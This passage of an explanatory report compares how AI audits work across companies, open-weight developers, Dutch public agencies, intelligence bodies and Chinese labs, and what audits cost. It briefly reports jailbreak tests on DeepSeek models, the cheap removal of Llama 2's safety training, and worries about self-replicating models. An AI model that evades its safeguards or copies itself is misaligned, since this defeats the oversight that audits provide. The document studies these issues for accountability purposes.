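Like the hospital, the company had trouble getting information from an outside partner. When the auditors asked how the partner had collected its training data, an employee replied that the partner had not shared this information, despite requests. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company audits only the systems it builds itself, its divisions may outsource their riskiest projects.

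*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by researchers at Google, assumes much more central authority. It proposes an internal audit with five stages, in which auditors settle what the product is for, identify who is involved, collect documents, test the system, and compare the results with the company's principles. The auditors are employees with direct access to systems and staff, and in some cases they can make a product team write documents it should have written earlier. Their findings can lead managers to abandon a product before launch.

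The paper illustrates this with an invented consultancy, so the example shows how such an audit could work but is not evidence of how well it works. At AstraZeneca, a central board reviewed high-risk uses of AI, but each business area was responsible for putting the principles into practice. An auditor who found the same fault in four divisions might have needed four managers to agree to fix it.

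Central authority creates its own difficulty, because the people who can cancel a product also employ the auditors. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the framework, had both left Google by February 2021, after a dispute that began over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said that Gebru had resigned, which she disputes, and that it had dismissed Mitchell for breaking its code of conduct. Whichever account is right, an internal auditor has less protection than an outsider with a fixed contract.

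For a decentralised company, the best substitute is probably a central register in which every division has to list its AI systems, including those it buys. The auditor can then choose projects at random. Mökander and Floridi suggest using the same legal checks everywhere and adapting the more open-ended questions about risk to each division. They saw managers start discussing the principles with their teams because an audit was coming. But they did not measure the audit's effect on AI systems, so their study can't show whether any of this makes AI safer. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctorate, as the paper discloses.

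### Developers that publish their models' weights

When a developer publishes its model's weights, outsiders can examine the model without the developer's permission. In September 2025 the US testing centre CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which openly wants American AI to win. But anyone with the weights and enough computing power can repeat the tests, so bias would be easier to expose than in tests of a model whose weights are secret.

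An outsider with a model's weights still can't tell what test results the developer saw before release, and often can't reconstruct the training data. Nor can they see how the model is later used, since people can modify a copy and run it on their own computers. In 2023 researchers largely removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

Once a developer has released a model's weights, the condition that an audit has consequences is no longer met, because the developer can't recall the weights. It can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it.

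Suppose a fault does one unit of harm a week. If Larkfield repairs it for every customer after four weeks, the total is 4 units. If people keep using an open model for three years without updating it, the total is 156. If a corrected version appears after four weeks and stops nine-tenths of the harm from then on, the total falls to about 19. The last figure is probably too low for deliberate misuse, because criminals have a strong reason to keep the faulty version.

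An audit of an open model therefore has to come before release and cover what the model could do after someone modifies it. OpenAI did a version of this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of o3, a model OpenAI already sold. Outside experts, including METR, reviewed the method. This is a much better test than asking the unmodified model harmful questions, but it depends on the testers being at least as skilled as future attackers, who will have years to improve their methods.

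Developers can also make a dangerous ability harder to restore. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material about biological threats from a model's training data. The resulting model resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such material, although it could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. An auditor would have to see the training data to check this kind of safeguard, so auditors still need access to the company even when it publishes the weights.

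Releasing a model in stages can allow an audit to still have some consequences for a while. OpenAI published progressively larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months in 2019, which gave it time to watch for misuse. But in 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, somebody leaked them within about a week.

### Public agencies

A benefits agency gains little from a good audit report because it has no rivals. A tenant who distrusts the software that decides on rent allowance can't apply to a different government. Investors and insurers don't put much pressure on the agency either. Under the model of the decision to submit to an audit, few agencies would volunteer, because the gain from a clean report is close to zero and a bad one could still embarrass a minister.

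The Netherlands replaces these incentives with law. Its Court of Audit can demand the information it needs from ministries and many other bodies with public tasks, and they can't refuse. Ministers don't choose their auditor, and the Court's board members normally serve until retirement, so auditors needn't fear losing a client. The Court can't order an agency to change an algorithm, but it reports to parliament, where members can question the minister responsible and, in an extreme case, force the minister to resign.

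For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit chose algorithms that affected many people or carried high risks, from different areas of government. It judged them against a set of basic requirements it had written the year before, because the government had none. Three of the nine met every requirement.

Many of the failures were mundane. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. The national identity office had outsourced an algorithm that judged the quality of passport photographs and could not verify for itself that the judgements were correct, so it would not have known if the algorithm worked worse for some groups.

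The state secretary for digitisation acted on the report at once. But in its news release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", because they seemed at odds with the state secretary's intentions. So the duty to answer produced a quick reaction from one part of government and resistance from others. According to NL Times, the police have since dropped the crime-forecasting system, though the audit may not have been the reason.

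The Netherlands Court of Audit has kept auditing algorithms, which is unusual among the cases here. In a letter to parliament, Szabó (2025), then the state secretary responsible, reported that the Court examines three algorithms in its yearly audit, as in previous years. For its *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Court surveyed 70 organisations, which reported 433 AI systems, many of them experimental or already abandoned. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether they were performing as expected. The organisations had entered only 5% of all the systems in the government's public register.

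In May 2026 the Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) published an examination of another police algorithm, the iTrechter ("i-funnel"), in *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*. The iTrechter searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for patterns that suggest a crime. The Court checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them at least partly. For example, a prosecutor has to approve each search profile, and no profile may run for more than a year.

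The police had nevertheless failed to carry out a legally required privacy assessment. The motorway team that the Court studied also did not record what happened after the system flagged a car, so nobody could tell how often it was right. Even so, the result was better than the police's result in 2022, though it concerns a different algorithm and so is only weak evidence that they have improved. Another of the Court's 2026 reports, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS*, calls for improvements to an algorithm that customs officers use for export controls.

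NL Times put the number of AI systems in use across the surveyed organisations at about 120 or more, so at three a year the Court would need about 40 years to examine each one once. The Court can choose the riskiest, but it may not know which those are. Its nine algorithms in 2022 did not include software that the probation service uses to produce reports for judges to use in sentencing. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that a government inspectorate found serious errors in this software, which is used in about 44,000 cases a year. Since 2018 the service had been applying the formula for convicted people to suspects and vice versa. The software also relied on old data about Swedish prisoners.

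Switching off a faulty algorithm can also do harm. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. An auditor who recommends withdrawing an algorithm should compare it with what will replace it.

### Military and intelligence bodies

Outside readers are the hardest thing to replace in a security agency. A report on how well a model picks targets could help an enemy deceive it, so the agency has a good reason to keep the findings secret, but it could give the same reason for hiding a failure. Lawmakers often leave these bodies out altogether. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Dutch survey of 433 systems also excluded military and intelligence AI.

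The usual substitute is an inspector with a security clearance. The CTIVD, a Dutch review committee, has direct access to the computer systems of the country's two intelligence services. It publishes what it can and puts the rest in classified annexes. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors examine how the intelligence agencies use their surveillance powers. The prime minister, who is politically responsible for the agencies, can remove sensitive passages from the commissioner's annual report before publication.

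Secret oversight can work slowly even when the overseer has power. From 2006 the US National Security Agency automatically compared newly collected phone records with an "alert list" of numbers. The court supervising the programme had allowed such searches only for numbers reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. In January 2009 government lawyers discovered that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, or about 11%, met this standard. The court then restricted the agency's use of the records.

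The error lasted nearly three years under a judge's supervision because the judge relied on the agency's own description of its software. The public learned of it in 2013, when the government declassified the documents after Edward Snowden's leaks. A modern AI system is far more complex than the alert list, so a judge would find it harder to understand from a written description.

Inspectors inside the government also depend on it for their jobs. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons, including those that use AI, work in realistic conditions, and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the office from 94 people to about 45. Hegseth said the cut would save money and bring in new weapons faster, but a company under a compulsory audit can't halve its auditor's staff for any reason.

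A closed committee of legislators can receive the full report, but its members can't show it to an outside expert to ask whether the agency's explanation makes sense, so they need their own technical staff with clearances. An agency could also publish counts of faults found and repaired, and set a date for declassifying the rest. None of this would let a citizen check whether the inspectors had looked in the right places.

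### Laboratories in China

China already requires many AI companies to pass tests before a launch. Since August 2023, any company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. Companies are under more pressure to take part than under most Western laws, and failing has heavier consequences, because a company that fails can't legally launch its service.

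A technical document from 2024 sets out the tests, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company, or an assessor it hires, asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers have to be acceptable. The model also has to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and it can refuse no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The last rule is a good one, because without it a developer could pass by making the model refuse almost everything.

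These thresholds suit everyday content better than rare disasters. A model that gives unacceptable answers 5% of the time would almost always pass the first test. If it answered a million questions a day, it would give 50,000 unacceptable answers. A government might tolerate that for rude remarks, but not for instructions on making a weapon.

The filing system's main gap is evidence about the most severe risks. The 2024 document urges developers to pay attention to long-term dangers, such as models that copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but doesn't include them among its 31 risks. The filing rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally, where Apollo Research thinks some of the worst risks arise. The regulator publishes the names of approved services but not their test results. A company can carry out the assessment itself, although officials may run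 their own tests before approving the service.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication. It reported that none had crossed its "red lines". The laboratory has state backing and develops its own models, so it is more like a well-informed competitor than an independent auditor.

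A foreign auditor would find it very hard to get employee-like access to a leading Chinese company, since officials in China and in the auditor's country might see such access as a security risk. The main substitute is to test published weights, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models. This works only while Chinese developers keep publishing their best models, and it doesn't show how a company decides whether a model is safe to release.

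The table compares the six kinds of organisation.

| Organisation | Weakest condition | Possible substitute | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm using bought-in AI | Access to the supplier's model | Tests of the whole system; rights in the contract | Some audits of single products, but mostly proposals |
| Decentralised company | Participation by every division | A central register; random choice of projects | An outside audit at AstraZeneca, without technical tests |
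| Open-weight developer | Consequences after release | Tests of modified versions before release; release in stages | OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss; government tests of DeepSeek |
| Public agency | Voluntary participation | A legal right of access; reports to parliament | Regular Dutch audits since 2022 |
| Military or intelligence body | Reporting to outsiders | Cleared inspectors; published counts of faults and repairs | Inspections of surveillance; Pentagon weapons tests |
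| Chinese laboratory | Access to evidence about the most severe risks | Tests of published weights | Compulsory content tests; the Shanghai laboratory's tests |

### What a small organisation can afford

AstraZeneca's audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, even without technical tests. That is a little more than one person's working year, which is negligible for a company with 76,000 staff but more than a tenth of the annual working time of a company with ten. A small firm would have less to examine, but some of the work, such as writing down who is responsible for what, doesn't shrink in proportion.

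Prices for a single system are easier to compare. According to Mökander and Floridi, an estimate for the European Commission put the average cost of certifying an AI system under the AI Act at €16,800 to €23,000, or 10–14% of the cost of developing it. These figures imply a development cost of about €165,000. For a system that cost €5 million, the same fee would be less than half a per cent of the development cost. Critics thought the estimate was too low.

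A flat requirement would therefore fall hardest on small developers, and many would gain little from it. An audit is worth its cost if

r × p × H > c,

where p is the chance of a serious fault, H is the harm it would do, r is the share of that expected harm that the audit prevents, and c is the cost. Raji and colleagues' invented consultancy has one client that wants a photo booth to detect smiles and another that wants to screen families for child abuse. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of a serious fault and an audit would prevent half the harm. If the photo booth's fault would cost €20,000 in refunds, the audit is worth €1,000. If the screening tool's fault would do €5 million of harm, it is worth €250,000. A €20,000 audit makes sense only for the screening tool.

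The formula does not include company size. A six-person start-up could build the screening tool, and a huge company could build the photo booth. Illinois's audit law bases its thresholds on computing power and revenue because outsiders can check them, but a small company with a dangerous product would fall below those thresholds.

Scaling audits to risk avoids this error, but someone has to decide which systems are risky and may misjudge them. AstraZeneca sorted its systems into low, medium and high risk, according to the harm they could do and how far they acted without human judgement. In the Dutch survey, government organisations put most of their AI systems in the lowest risk category, and the Court found that they had an incentive to do so. A company that pays for its own audits would have an even stronger incentive to rate its systems as low risk.

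Random sampling is a remedy here too, and it takes fairly little work. If 20% of an organisation's "low risk" labels are wrong, a regulator who checks only ten at random has about an 89% chance of finding at least one error.

Small organisations can also share audits. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, regulators in several countries accept one audit of a manufacturer instead of each doing their own. Suppose 100 hospitals use Larkfield's model and each would pay €20,000 for a separate audit, or €2 million in all. If they instead jointly paid €100,000 for a thorough audit of Larkfield, and each spent €5,000 checking its own records and screens, the total would be €600,000. The joint auditor would also have more bargaining power with Larkfield than any one hospital. However, all 100 hospitals would depend on the same auditor, so any problem it missed would affect them all.

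There may not be enough auditors for all the organisations that need one. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which includes testing and advice as well as audits. The department wants third-party firms to serve businesses that lack the skills in-house, but acknowledges that these firms are a relatively small part of the market. If a law suddenly required every small business to buy an audit, many would probably buy a cheap one that checked only their paperwork.
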